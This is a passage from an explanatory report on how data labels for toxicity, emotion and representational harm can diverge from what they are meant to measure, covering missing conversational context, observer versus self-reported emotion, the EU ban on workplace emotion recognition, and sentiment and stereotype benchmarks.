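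The researchers asked workers to rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three versions of the task. The first version showed only the tweet. The second also gave its likely dialect, estimated by software, and the third gave the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Different workers did each version. The table shows how often workers answered yes for tweets in African American English.

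| | Tweet only | With likely dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to you | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the ratings for "offensive to anyone". For "offensive to you", only the version with race had a significant effect.

The new instructions also told the workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave examples. Some workers may have followed this guidance, or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The software had inferred the dialect from the tweet's words, which the workers could already see. The experiment therefore shows that the information about the author and the guidance together changed the labels, but not how much each contributed.

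The original labels also affected models trained on them. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on one widely used set of tweets. It marked as offensive 46 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9 percent of those in English more typical of White users.

Annotators can disagree even when they know the author's group. Chance and colleagues recruited 21 annotators from groups that have reclaimed a slur and gave them 100 posts for each of three slurs. The annotators said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance in both cases, at 0.18 for authors in the group and 0.15 for outsiders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators still didn't know the author's intent or relationship to the reader, and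 interviews suggested that their own experiences with the words also influenced their answers. The sample was small, and the researchers did not try to make it representative.

### Giving context to language models

Language models now do much of this labelling, and context helps them in some tests. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, researchers gave four models a short description of the video or post each comment appeared under. The share of toxic comments they caught rose by an average of 12 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 494 toxic comments with the description and 912 without it. This measure doesn't count false alarms, so a model could also score higher by flagging more comments, toxic or not.

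Yue found that context can make a model's errors worse. The study compared language models with human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". Among comments that the human raters had found non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those with no form of "you" and 51 percent of those with four or more. The corresponding rates for an individual human rater, judged against the others, were 6 and 10 percent.

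People address each other more often later in a thread. As a result, Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while human labels showed it falling by 0.12 points.

Showing Haiku the previous comment increased the difference between its trend among replies and the human trend from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, even though the comment shows that "you" is the person being answered. The difference for a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed. The human raters had not seen the previous comment, which could have made the comparison unfair to the models. But when Yue used the raters from the follow-up study, who had seen it, the difference for Haiku was even larger, at 2.05 points.

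Some datasets also use language models to supply the missing context. *ModelCitizens* (2025) adds model-written conversations to existing comments. Annotators can then judge a comment as part of a discussion, but the added text can't recover what people said in the original discussion.

### Why more annotators don't fix it

A common response to unreliable labels is to ask more people. Chew and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. Adding annotators reduces the error from their individual leanings and from momentary slips, but not the error from the item itself. A missing thread can cause item error because it can mislead every annotator in the same way.

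Suppose a comment deserves a toxicity rating of 20 out of 100, but looks 45 points more toxic without its thread. Annotators' leanings typically move a rating by 15 points up or down, and slips move it by 10, for a combined typical random error of about 18. Annotators call the comment toxic if they would rate it above 50. If the random errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the results are as follows.

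| Annotators | Expected average rating | Typical random error in the average | Chance that most say "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 18 | 80% |
| 3 | 65 | 10 | 89% |
| 5 | 65 | 8 | 94% |
| 11 | 65 | 5 | 99% |

The extra annotators make the average more precise, but it converges to 65 instead of 20. Each additional pair also makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

Agreement between annotators doesn't reveal this kind of error either. In the larger Wikipedia dataset, Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured agreement of 0.72 among workers who saw comments alone and 0.70 among those who also saw the context. Missing context does sometimes cause disagreement, as it may have with the reclaimed slurs. Chew and colleagues give the example of "Oh, that's just perfect", which could be sincere or sarcastic, so even one person might label it differently on two occasions. Researchers can use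 disagreement to find comments that need a second look, but when all the annotators make the same mistake, the wrong label looks reliable.

Chew and colleagues tested their framework on natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their choices. Two months later, they judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense.

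The results depended on what counted as an error. When an error meant choosing a label other than the one the group had found most convincing, differences between items were the largest source of error, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale, compared with 0.30 for differences between annotators. A third standard deviation, 0.22, was meant to represent momentary variation, but it came from scoring the same label in two ways instead of from two separate attempts at the task. When an error meant that an annotator later rejected their own explanation, the standard deviation fell to 0.05 for items and rose to 1.19 for annotators.

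The researchers concluded that the annotators mostly had different but consistent interpretations. If so, a majority vote would discard legitimate readings as mistakes. But the study covered only four annotators and one task, so its finding may not apply to toxicity labels.

The study also couldn't measure errors that all four annotators shared, because it treated their own judgements as the correct answers. If everyone misread a sentence in the same way and stood by that reading, both methods would count it as correct. The experiments with threads could detect such errors because the second group of raters saw context the first group hadn't.

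## Emotion labels given by onlookers

A wrong toxicity label is often easy to correct because the missing thread still exists, but an emotion label is harder to check even with the full thread. If a woman writes "Great, another meeting", her colleagues can read every earlier message and still not know whether she was annoyed. She knows better than they do, but the people who build emotion datasets rarely ask writers what they felt.

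### What "angry" can mean

Suppose a man who is furious with his boss smiles at her, and she thinks he's pleased. Later he sends her a curt email that he means as a protest, and she assumes he was in a hurry. The first misunderstanding arises because he hid what he felt. In the second, he tried to show it and she missed it. A label such as "angry" can therefore refer to any of three targets:

| Target | Question | Who could supply the label |
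|---|---|---|
| Felt emotion | What is the person experiencing? | the person |
| Expressed emotion | What is the person showing or trying to convey? | the person, or an expert who records facial movements |
| Perceived emotion | What do other people think the person feels? | onlookers |

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that psychologists have often confused the emotion a person feels with the emotion viewers perceive. Many experiments presented as tests of how well people recognise emotions used photographs of people posing emotions they didn't feel, so the experiments could only measure what viewers perceived.

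Felt and expressed emotion can differ partly because the face has two control systems, one voluntary and one involuntary. Some patients with brain damage can smile on request but don't smile when something pleases them, while others smile when pleased but can't do so on request. In most people the two systems work together, so a smile may reflect happiness, politeness or both.

How much the distinction matters depends on one's theory of emotion. *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Stark and Hoey, 2021) describes several. Under basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made influential, emotions such as anger and fear each have a characteristic expression that people everywhere can recognise. If so, an onlooker's label is a good proxy for the feeling. A rival theory treats facial expressions as social signals that provide no evidence about a person's inner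 state. Stark and Hoey find that most commercial emotion AI relies on basic emotion theory and related theories.

### Where the labels come from

*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 datasets of emotion in text. In 13 of them, crowd workers, trained annotators or experts supplied the labels. One of these is GoEmotions, which contains 58,009 Reddit comments averaging 13 words each. Crowd workers labelled the comments using a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". No one asked the commenters how they had felt, so the labels record the emotions the crowd workers perceived.

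In the other two datasets, the writers labeled their own emotions. One came from a survey that asked people to describe events in which they had felt each of seven emotions. Shu and colleagues built the other from 33,679 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, usually in phrases like "I feel afraid". The researchers hid the emotion word and asked language models to fill it in, but the models rarely got it right. Collecting posts like these is an easy way to get self-reported labels, but it leaves out people who didn't name what they felt.

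People photographed for face datasets are often told how to pose. For the Radboud Faces Database, researchers told people which parts of the face to move, without naming an emotion. The standard instructions for disgust, for example, are to wrinkle the nose and part the lips. The label "disgust" therefore records the pose the researchers asked for. Dawel and colleagues report that Radboud and three other sources of mostly posed faces supplied the pictures for two-thirds of face-perception studies in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020.

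Other face datasets use labels from onlookers. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, trained a neural network on 247,292 clips of faces from YouTube. English speakers in India chose every emotion that seemed to fit each clip, giving 342,546 ratings, or about 1.4 per clip. The network therefore learned to predict which emotions these raters would choose for a face.

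For speech, researchers often replace named emotions with two scales. *Activation* runs from calm to excited, and *valence* runs from negative to positive. MSP-Podcast, a dataset with 237 hours of podcast recordings, contains observers' ratings on both. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) wrote that they knew of only two audio datasets in which speakers had rated themselves on these scales.

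### Asking the authors of posts

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested observer labels using 729 posts from the previous year, submitted by 123 social media users in the United States. The users labelled each of their own posts with all the emotions it expressed, choosing from the GoEmotions list.

Six other people then labelled screenshots of each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task. Li and colleagues took the majority vote within each set of annotators and compared it with the author's answer.

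*Precision* is the share of the emotions marked by annotators that the author had also marked. *Recall* is the share of the author's emotions that the annotators found. F1, which here runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores for the separate emotions, so a rare emotion such as remorse counts as much as joy.

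| Annotators | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 | Macro F1 with seven broad categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group as the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Different demographic group | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

In some errors, annotators chose a similar emotion, such as excitement instead of joy. But scores remained low when Li and colleagues merged the 28 labels into seven categories, so annotators must also have chosen emotions quite different from those the writers chose.

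The models did better than people because they found more of the authors' emotions. They tended to mark more emotions per post, and were no more likely to be right about the ones they marked. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may score higher. Some posts give any annotator little evidence of what the author felt. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and labelled it with love, excitement and optimism. Other posts were replies to Reddit discussions that the screenshots left out.

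Annotators from the author's own group had a small but statistically significant advantage. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

The people who wrote the posts labelled the emotion each post expressed, not what they had felt. The study therefore compares expressed with perceived emotion, and it can't show how closely either matched what the writers felt.

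### Customers and polite thanks

Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, came closer to measuring felt emotion. They had 179 people chat with what appeared to be a customer-service bot. A human operator secretly wrote the replies and steered each conversation towards a good, neutral or bad ending. Participants later labelled their own emotions in their first conversation, and three outside annotators labelled the same 838 messages.

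The researchers measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The annotators disagreed with one another 39 percent as much as they would have by chance (alpha = 0.61), but they disagreed with the participants 79 percent as much (average alpha = 0.21).

Annotators can agree with each other and still misjudge what a participant felt. The three annotators almost always agreed about gratitude, with an alpha of 0.96, probably because customers wrote "thank you". But of the messages labelled with gratitude by an annotator or the participant, 56 percent got that label only from the annotator, presumably because many customers were just being polite. By contrast, participants often reported fear and relief when annotators saw no sign of them.

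The participants played customers in invented scenarios, which limits how far the findings apply to real complaints. A person pretending to have lost a suitcase may write angrily but feel very little, so the gap could be smaller among real customers.

### Predicting how speakers feel

El-Tawil and colleagues tested whether models trained on observer labels could predict self-reports. They trained models on the podcast ratings and applied them to MuSE, a dataset of 273 monologues. The speakers in MuSE each talked naturally for about two minutes, then rated their own activation and valence.

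They used the *concordance correlation coefficient*, or CCC, which measures how closely two sets of ratings match. For ratings x and y with means μ, standard deviations σ and correlation ρ,

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

A constant error lowers the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) but not an ordinary correlation. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 and an observer rates everyone exactly 0.2 too high, the correlation is still 1, but the CCC falls to 0.67.

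| MuSE monologues | CCC with observers' ratings | CCC with speakers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, audio model | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Valence, text model | 0.64 | 0.31 |

The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the observers rated short segments while the speakers rated whole monologues. But averaging the models' predictions over all the segments in a monologue still didn't raise the CCC with the speakers' ratings much above zero for activation.

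The observers' ratings agreed poorly with the speakers' own, which helps to explain the drop. When El-Tawil and colleagues averaged the observers' ratings over each monologue, the CCC with the speakers' ratings was −0.18 for activation and 0.35 for valence. A model that copied the observers perfectly would get those same scores. For valence, the text model was already close to that limit, so more training on observer labels would probably have done little to improve its predictions of what speakers reported.

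The models did much better when the content mattered to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues used a language model to rate each sample's personal significance from 1 to 5. The CCC for valence reached roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the most significant samples but was almost zero for the least significant monologues in MuSE. Perhaps people describing a bereavement or a new job show more of what they feel than people discussing something trivial.

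That result needs more testing. The language model that rated significance also made the predictions that reached 0.8, and the researchers checked only a random tenth of its ratings for obvious errors. Significant topics may also be more often very happy or very sad. A wider spread of feelings is easier to predict, even if people don't express them more openly. The researchers found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but very happy and very sad topics could cancel out in that calculation.

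### The dispute over faces

People have argued for longer about judging emotion from faces than from posts or podcasts. In a major 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her co-authors challenged the assumptions behind basic emotion theory. Stark and Hoey quote their conclusion that facial movements are "considerably more variable and dependent on context than the common view allows".

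Barrett also co-wrote *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021), which used 604 photographs of professional actors, each responding to a detailed scenario. In one scenario, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. A group of 839 people read the scenarios without seeing the photographs and rated how strongly each evoked 13 emotions. Experts recorded which facial muscles the actors had moved.

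Actors scowled only about 30 percent of the time when portraying anger, and about half of all scowls came from scenarios about something else. Basic emotion theory predicts that most actors in angry scenarios would scowl and that actors in other scenarios rarely would. Software that treated every scowl as anger would have missed about 70 percent of the angry poses and mislabeled about half of the scowls. Fear, happiness and surprise fitted the theory better, but only moderately well.

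Context also affected what viewers perceived. Other participants rated each face either alone or with its scenario. Ratings of the face with its scenario correlated more strongly with ratings of the scenario alone (a median correlation of 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (0.66). The face contributed more than the scenario only for anger.

Photographs leave out movement, and the actors were portraying emotions they may not have felt. But Le Mau and colleagues cite similar results for felt emotion. In a meta-analysis of 76 studies, people feeling one of six basic emotions showed the expected expression only 22 percent of the time.

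Cowen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about what faces reveal. They showed 2,185 short videos of births, accidents, practical jokes and other emotional subjects to 1,332 people who took the survey in English and 61 who took it in Japanese. Participants filmed their own reactions and reported what they felt, choosing from 34 emotions. People who couldn't see the original videos rated the recorded faces, and so did the network trained on YouTube clips. The researchers then tried to predict the average reported feeling for each video from these ratings.

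Predictions based on average facial reactions correlated with average feelings at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. In the combined data, the correlation was above 0.9 for amusement, disgust, joy and surprise. The researchers adjusted for the limited number of reactions to each video, so these figures are estimates for very large audiences. The judgements of the faces were observer labels, so the study is good evidence that such labels can reveal how a group felt.

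The study's instructions probably helped. After people in a pilot study said they had suppressed their reactions, the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings. Someone in a meeting or a classroom might hide their feelings instead.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Le Mau and colleagues tested whether individual poses matched fixed patterns such as the scowl. Cowen and colleagues used a statistical model to find more complicated patterns in the averages. The model worked much less well on individual recordings, where one person's face predicted the average feeling about a video with a correlation of only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan.

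The two research groups still disagree about why expressions vary. Le Mau and colleagues argue that people adapt their faces to the situation, so the same movement can mean different things. Cowen and colleagues attribute much of the difference between cultures to intensity. When they applied a model trained on American faces to Japanese ones, its predictions had a correlation of 0.01 with average feelings. The correlation rose to 0.67 after they adjusted for how strongly people in each country tended to move their faces. This supports their explanation for these two countries, but software without the adjustment would have been useless in Japan.

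### Predictable groups and unpredictable people

A weak signal can be informative when there are enough people. Suppose 70 percent of viewers find one video funny and 30 percent find another funny, and that 60 percent of amused viewers smile, but so do 40 percent of those who aren't amused. Then 54 percent will smile at the first video and 46 percent at the second. With 1,000 viewers for each, that difference is large enough to identify the funnier video.

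If the two audiences are the same size, half of all the viewers were amused. For an onlooker who doesn't know which video a viewer saw, her smile raises the chance that she was amused from 50 to 60 percent. Labeling every smiling viewer as amused would therefore be wrong four times in ten.

Cowen and colleagues' data have a further source of variation, because people react differently to the same video. If one recording captures a share v of the variation in the audience's typical expression, the average of n recordings captures

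nv / (nv + 1 − v)

They estimated v at 14.5 percent in the United States and 3.1 percent in Japan. The formula then gives:

| Recordings averaged | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 63% | 24% |
| 100 | 94% | 76% |

This explains why single recordings correlated so weakly with feelings. In the United States, one recording's correlation with the typical expression could be at most √0.145, or 0.38. Multiplying that by 0.70, the correlation between typical expressions and average feelings, gives 0.27, close to the observed 0.26.

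These figures measure how well one person's face predicts what the audience felt, not what that person felt. Cowen and colleagues found that faces did reflect personal reactions, which accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in reported feelings that expressions could explain. But they couldn't establish how accurately a face reveals one person's feelings, because they didn't know how reliable a single self-report was. A film studio could therefore use averages to learn which trailer amuses audiences more, but the study doesn't give an employer good grounds for using a camera to decide whether one worker is unhappy.

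### When perceived emotion is the right target

Readers' labels are better than the author's when the goal is to predict how an expression will come across. For example, a writing assistant that warns "this email may sound angry" should predict readers' reactions, regardless of the sender's mood.

Dawel and colleagues similarly argue that perceived emotion is worth studying because people respond to what they see. They compare it with research on trustworthy-looking faces. People are poor at judging from a face who is trustworthy, but their impressions still influence elections and criminal sentences.

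The target must then specify whose perception it is. The network trained on YouTube clips learned the judgements of English speakers in India, and viewers elsewhere might see the same faces differently. Dawel and colleagues found that viewers often don't regard posed expressions as genuine, so posed photographs may also be a poor guide to everyday perception.

An onlooker's label becomes a proxy when someone uses it to measure what a person felt. A model trained on readers' impressions can estimate how many people would think a customer sounds grateful. If a company uses that model to count customers who *felt* grateful, Labat and colleagues' results suggest that the count will include many who were only polite.

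### Errors in self-reports

Self-reports aren't a perfect measure of feeling either, because people may not understand their own emotions or may not want to admit them. The available labels can also be inadequate. In the customer-service study, participants sometimes reported that none of the labels fitted, but the annotators never did.

Li and colleagues judged that 9.2 percent of the labels authors gave their own posts had no reasonable connection to the posts. They kept these labels because they couldn't tell whether an author had been careless or had experienced something that the post didn't reveal. Some apparent annotator errors may therefore be errors by authors.

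Unreliable reports also limit how well any model can appear to perform. Suppose people rate the same feeling twice, their two answers correlate at 0.5, and the errors are random. Even a perfect measure of the feeling would then correlate at only √0.5, or about 0.71, with a single report. A model that reached 0.6 would therefore be tracking the feeling more closely than it appeared to.

The timing of self-ratings also matters. In MuSE, people rated themselves immediately after speaking. In IEMOCAP, the other speech dataset that El-Tawil and colleagues used, speakers acted out conversations and later rated themselves while watching the recordings.

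| | When speakers rated themselves | CCC with observers, activation | CCC with observers, valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE | just after speaking | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| IEMOCAP | after watching a recording | 0.56 | 0.78 |

El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing probably explains the higher agreement in IEMOCAP. People watching recordings of themselves see and hear what an observer would, and may partly judge their feelings from that. If so, these later reports are easier to predict because they resemble observer labels, not because they are more accurate. The comparison can't confirm this, since acted emotion may also be easier for observers to recognise.

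An alternative is to label emotion from the situation without asking anyone, for instance by assuming that people who watch a sad film feel sad. But Dawel and colleagues point out that people don't all react to a situation in the same way. Felt emotion is therefore a construct that nobody can observe directly, but a dataset with both self-reports and observer labels at least makes it possible to see how much the label depends on who gives it.

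### The EU ban at work and in schools

The European Union has restricted emotion recognition partly because of this evidence. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's main AI law, lists emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions among the prohibited practices. The ban took effect in February 2025. Biometric Update notes exceptions for certain medical and safety purposes. In most other settings, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk, which brings extra obligations.

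Lawmakers explained their reasons in one of the law's recitals, the paragraphs that introduce its rules. The European Commission's *Recital 44* expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems because emotional expression varies between cultures, between situations and even within one person. It lists three shortcomings:

- **Limited reliability.** The same emotion doesn't consistently produce the same expression. The actors' scowls support this objection, as does the meta-analysis of felt emotion.
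- **Lack of specificity.** An expression can accompany several different emotions, as half of the scowls did.
- **Limited generalisability.** A system that works for one group may fail for another. The American model's failure in Japan is a clear example, though adjusting for intensity fixed much of the problem.

EPIC, a campaign group in Washington, goes further, referring to a "complete lack of scientific evidence that these systems work" in comments to the Dutch data protection authority quoted by Biometric Update. That is too strong a claim about all emotion recognition, because Cowen and colleagues predicted group averages well. But the evidence is much weaker for judging one person, which is what a manager or teacher would usually want to do.

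*Recital 44 Risks and limits of emotion-recognising AI systems*, on ai-act-law.eu, also gives a reason unrelated to accuracy. Lawmakers were concerned about the imbalance of power at work and in education, combined with the intrusiveness of the technology. An employee may find it hard to refuse monitoring, and more accurate monitoring could be more intrusive.

In June 2026, the European Parliament approved changes meant to simplify the law for companies. According to its announcement, *AI Act* (2026), the changes preserve the law's main provisions. The Commission's list still included the ban on emotion recognition in October 2026.

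The law defines "emotion recognition system" more narrowly than people do in everyday use. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18* describes a system that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include images of a person's face. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a system may monitor whether a pilot is tired. The definition also appears to exclude software that uses only the words of a message. An employer might therefore be free to score the mood of employees' chats, even though the annotators and models in Li and colleagues' study often failed to identify what authors meant to express.

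## Toxicity, sentiment and rule-breaking labels used in place of harm

Representational harm is harder to label than anger. Someone who writes a curt email knows whether she was angry, even if her colleagues guess wrong, but the people a text portrays may never read it. If a chatbot writes thousands of stories in which the nurses are women and the surgeons are men, readers may come to expect this and give a girl who has never used the chatbot less encouragement to become a surgeon. An annotator who rates just one of those stories, a pleasant one about a nurse, can't see the pattern.

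Developers usually label something simpler than harm, such as whether a sentence is toxic, has a negative tone or breaks a rule. These labels help find slurs and threats, but they miss polite stereotypes and flag some harmless text.

### Why the harm is hard to see

*Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) argues that most definitions of representational harm describe outward behaviour, such as derogatory language, and leave out what happens in people's minds. In one example, a lender's algorithm rates an applicant as a credit risk, but the lender still approves her loan. She has lost no money or opportunity, but a wrong rating could make her think less of herself.

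A negative portrayal isn't always harmful either. Chien and Danks suggest that describing less-educated people as less creditworthy may accurately reflect the economy and may help governments design better policies. Removing the association from a lending model could put people into debt they can't repay.

Many of the effects are also small for any one person. Suppose that reading stereotyped stories lowers a woman's chance of applying for a certain job from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. Among a million women, that is 1,000 fewer applications. To detect a difference *d* in a rate *p*, an experiment usually needs about

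n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

people in each of two groups, which here is 1.44 million. A harm can therefore be large in total and still be almost impossible to find by studying readers of a few texts.

### From one rating to a claim about harm

Suppose a developer cites a lower toxicity score as evidence that its new chatbot harms women less than the old one. Every step from the original ratings to that claim involves an assumption.

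| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| An annotator rates a sentence | Her reaction is a good guide to the effect on the people portrayed |
| Researchers combine several ratings into one label | Annotators who disagree with the majority are mistaken |
| A classifier learns the labels and scores new text | Its errors are similar for all groups and styles of writing |
| A cutoff turns each score into yes or no | A given score means the same thing everywhere |
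| The developer averages the results over many outputs | Harm can be counted one sentence at a time |
| The developer reports a lower average as less harm | The flagged sentences are the ones that affect people |

Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, has been used in these steps for almost a decade. Ahead of Perspective's closure on 31 December 2026, *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool. Social scientists used it to measure online discussion in 50 of these papers, and researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61.

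Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built Perspective, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The definition doesn't include harm to the people a comment describes. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment that casts doubt on even the part about leaving, because people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. The annotators used a looser rule that let them call a comment toxic if it either was rude or might drive people away.

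The cutoff causes trouble too. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.7, a common cutoff, correctly meant a 70 percent chance of toxicity in that dataset. On a website where only 5 percent of comments are toxic, the odds for a comment with the same score would be

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.12

or a chance of about 11 percent. A researcher who counted every such comment as toxic would be wrong about most of those near the cutoff.

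Some researchers also use Perspective's score for things it was not meant to measure. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, its F1 for detecting incivility in tweets from members of Congress was no higher than 0.33 out of 1 at any cutoff.

### Sentiment and regard

Sentiment software rates the tone of a text as positive, negative or neutral. Researchers have used it to look for bias by comparing the tone of sentences about different groups. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) found in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* that tone can be misleading. Two popular sentiment programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, though most people would think less of XYZ after reading it.

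The researchers proposed labelling *regard* instead, meaning how a sentence leads people to see the person or group it describes. Regard and sentiment can point in opposite directions:

| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard for XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy. | positive | negative |
| XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone. | negative | positive |

To see how often this happens, Sheng and colleagues had two early language models, including OpenAI's GPT-2, complete phrases such as "The woman worked as" and "The gay person was known for". Three annotators labelled 360 of the completed sentences for sentiment and regard, and 302 had usable majority labels. The table shows the correlations between the measures.

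| | Sentences about reputation | Sentences about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' sentiment and annotators' regard | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Software's sentiment and annotators' regard | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Sentiment is therefore a good stand-in for regard when humans judge it and the sentence says outright what people think of someone. It works less well for sentences about jobs, which can be neutral in tone even when the job carries a stigma. When the researchers scored 500 sentences for each group and type of phrase, the share of negative sentences generally differed more between groups for regard than for sentiment. The software that scored regard was trained on only 212 sentences and was right about four times in five, so the exact sizes of those differences are uncertain.

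Regard is closer to representational harm than tone is, but it still applies to one sentence at a time. "The woman worked as a babysitter" is a respectful sentence, and becomes a stereotype only if the model keeps giving women that sort of job. The annotators also saw "XYZ" in place of the group's name, so that prejudice wouldn't affect their answers. This sensible precaution removed context that some stereotypes depend on. Saying that XYZ loves dancing is an ordinary compliment, but it may be a cliché when a model keeps saying it about gay men.

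### Benchmarks for stereotypes

Some tests, such as StereoSet, measure stereotyping directly. StereoSet checks how often a language model rates a stereotypical wording as more likely than one that contradicts the stereotype, and treats an even split as ideal. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out that some of the stereotypes sound neutral or even flattering, such as "Asians are good at math", which makes the fairness score partly a matter of opinion. One annotator may read that example as praise, while another may consider it harmful because a teacher who believes it could overlook an Asian pupil's trouble with algebra.

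*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks built from pairs of contrasting sentences and found that they often lacked a clear definition of what they measured. Without one, it's hard to know what it would show if a model chose the stereotype in half the pairs, which is the ideal score. If a benchmark had equal numbers of pairs about race and gender, a model could get that score by choosing the stereotype in 80 percent of the race pairs and 20 percent of the gender pairs, though it treated neither subject evenly.

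StereoSet has fewer examples for religion and gender than for other subjects. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* notes that a model can therefore look fairer overall by improving on the common subjects while remaining biased on the rare ones.

### What annotators believe

Toxicity labels also depend on who gives them. The earlier work on dialect showed that telling annotators about an author changes their ratings. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) looked at the annotators themselves.

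In one of their two studies, 641 people in the United States rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing but no insults. The participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes. One set of questions, which the researchers call a scale of racist beliefs, measured resentment of racial minorities and denial that racial inequality exists.

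People who scored high on that scale rated the anti-Black posts much less racist (correlation −0.57). People who thought hate speech was harmful rated the posts more racist (0.53), and conservatives rated them less racist than liberals did (−0.44). People with more traditional values found the swearing more offensive (0.25).

The strongest of these results is partly due to the choice of posts. One of the anti-Black posts said that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", which is close to the beliefs the scale measures, and someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist. This is still a problem for a dataset, because the label then partly records whether the annotator shares the author's opinion.

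Other differences were small or absent. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and White participants rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English, although the researchers had expected them to. People who scored higher for racist beliefs rated those posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, or less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings.

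The other study resembled ordinary dataset construction: 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post received six ratings. Ratings of anti-Black posts were linked to raters' racist beliefs in the same direction as before, but more weakly. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

Recruiting annotators of different races may help less than hoped, since beliefs predicted the ratings of anti-Black posts better than race did. But it can still matter for individual posts. Suppose 80 percent of the group a joke portrays find it demeaning, compared with 20 percent of everyone else, and 13 percent of annotators belong to that group. A random annotator then has a 28 percent chance of objecting to the joke, and a majority of three annotators will object only 19 percent of the time, so the dataset will usually record the joke as harmless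 even though most of the people it portrays find it demeaning.

Sap and colleagues also ran a pilot test of whose opinions Perspective reflects. Its scores for anti-Black posts had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The researchers suggest that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of these posts, as the high scorers do. But a correlation measures how similarly two sets of ratings rank the posts, so it can't show that both are too low.

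### Describing an item and judging it

Even the same annotators might give different labels if they were asked a different question. Many moderation systems divide a rule into factual features. A forum that bans threats and obscenity, for example, can ask annotators whether each comment contains a threat or obscene language, train a model on the answers and remove whatever the model flags. This assumes that people who see a forbidden feature would also say the comment breaks the rule.

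In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption with 3,373 online workers in the United States and Canada. They wrote four simple rules, modelled on real ones, and collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each. An item broke a rule if it had any of three features.

| Items | Forbidden features | How much more often the feature questions produced a violation |
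|---|---|---|
| Outfits, for an office or school | a lot of bare skin; text or graphics; short shorts or a short skirt | under 8 points |
| School meals | high sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs, for a block of flats | large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 points |
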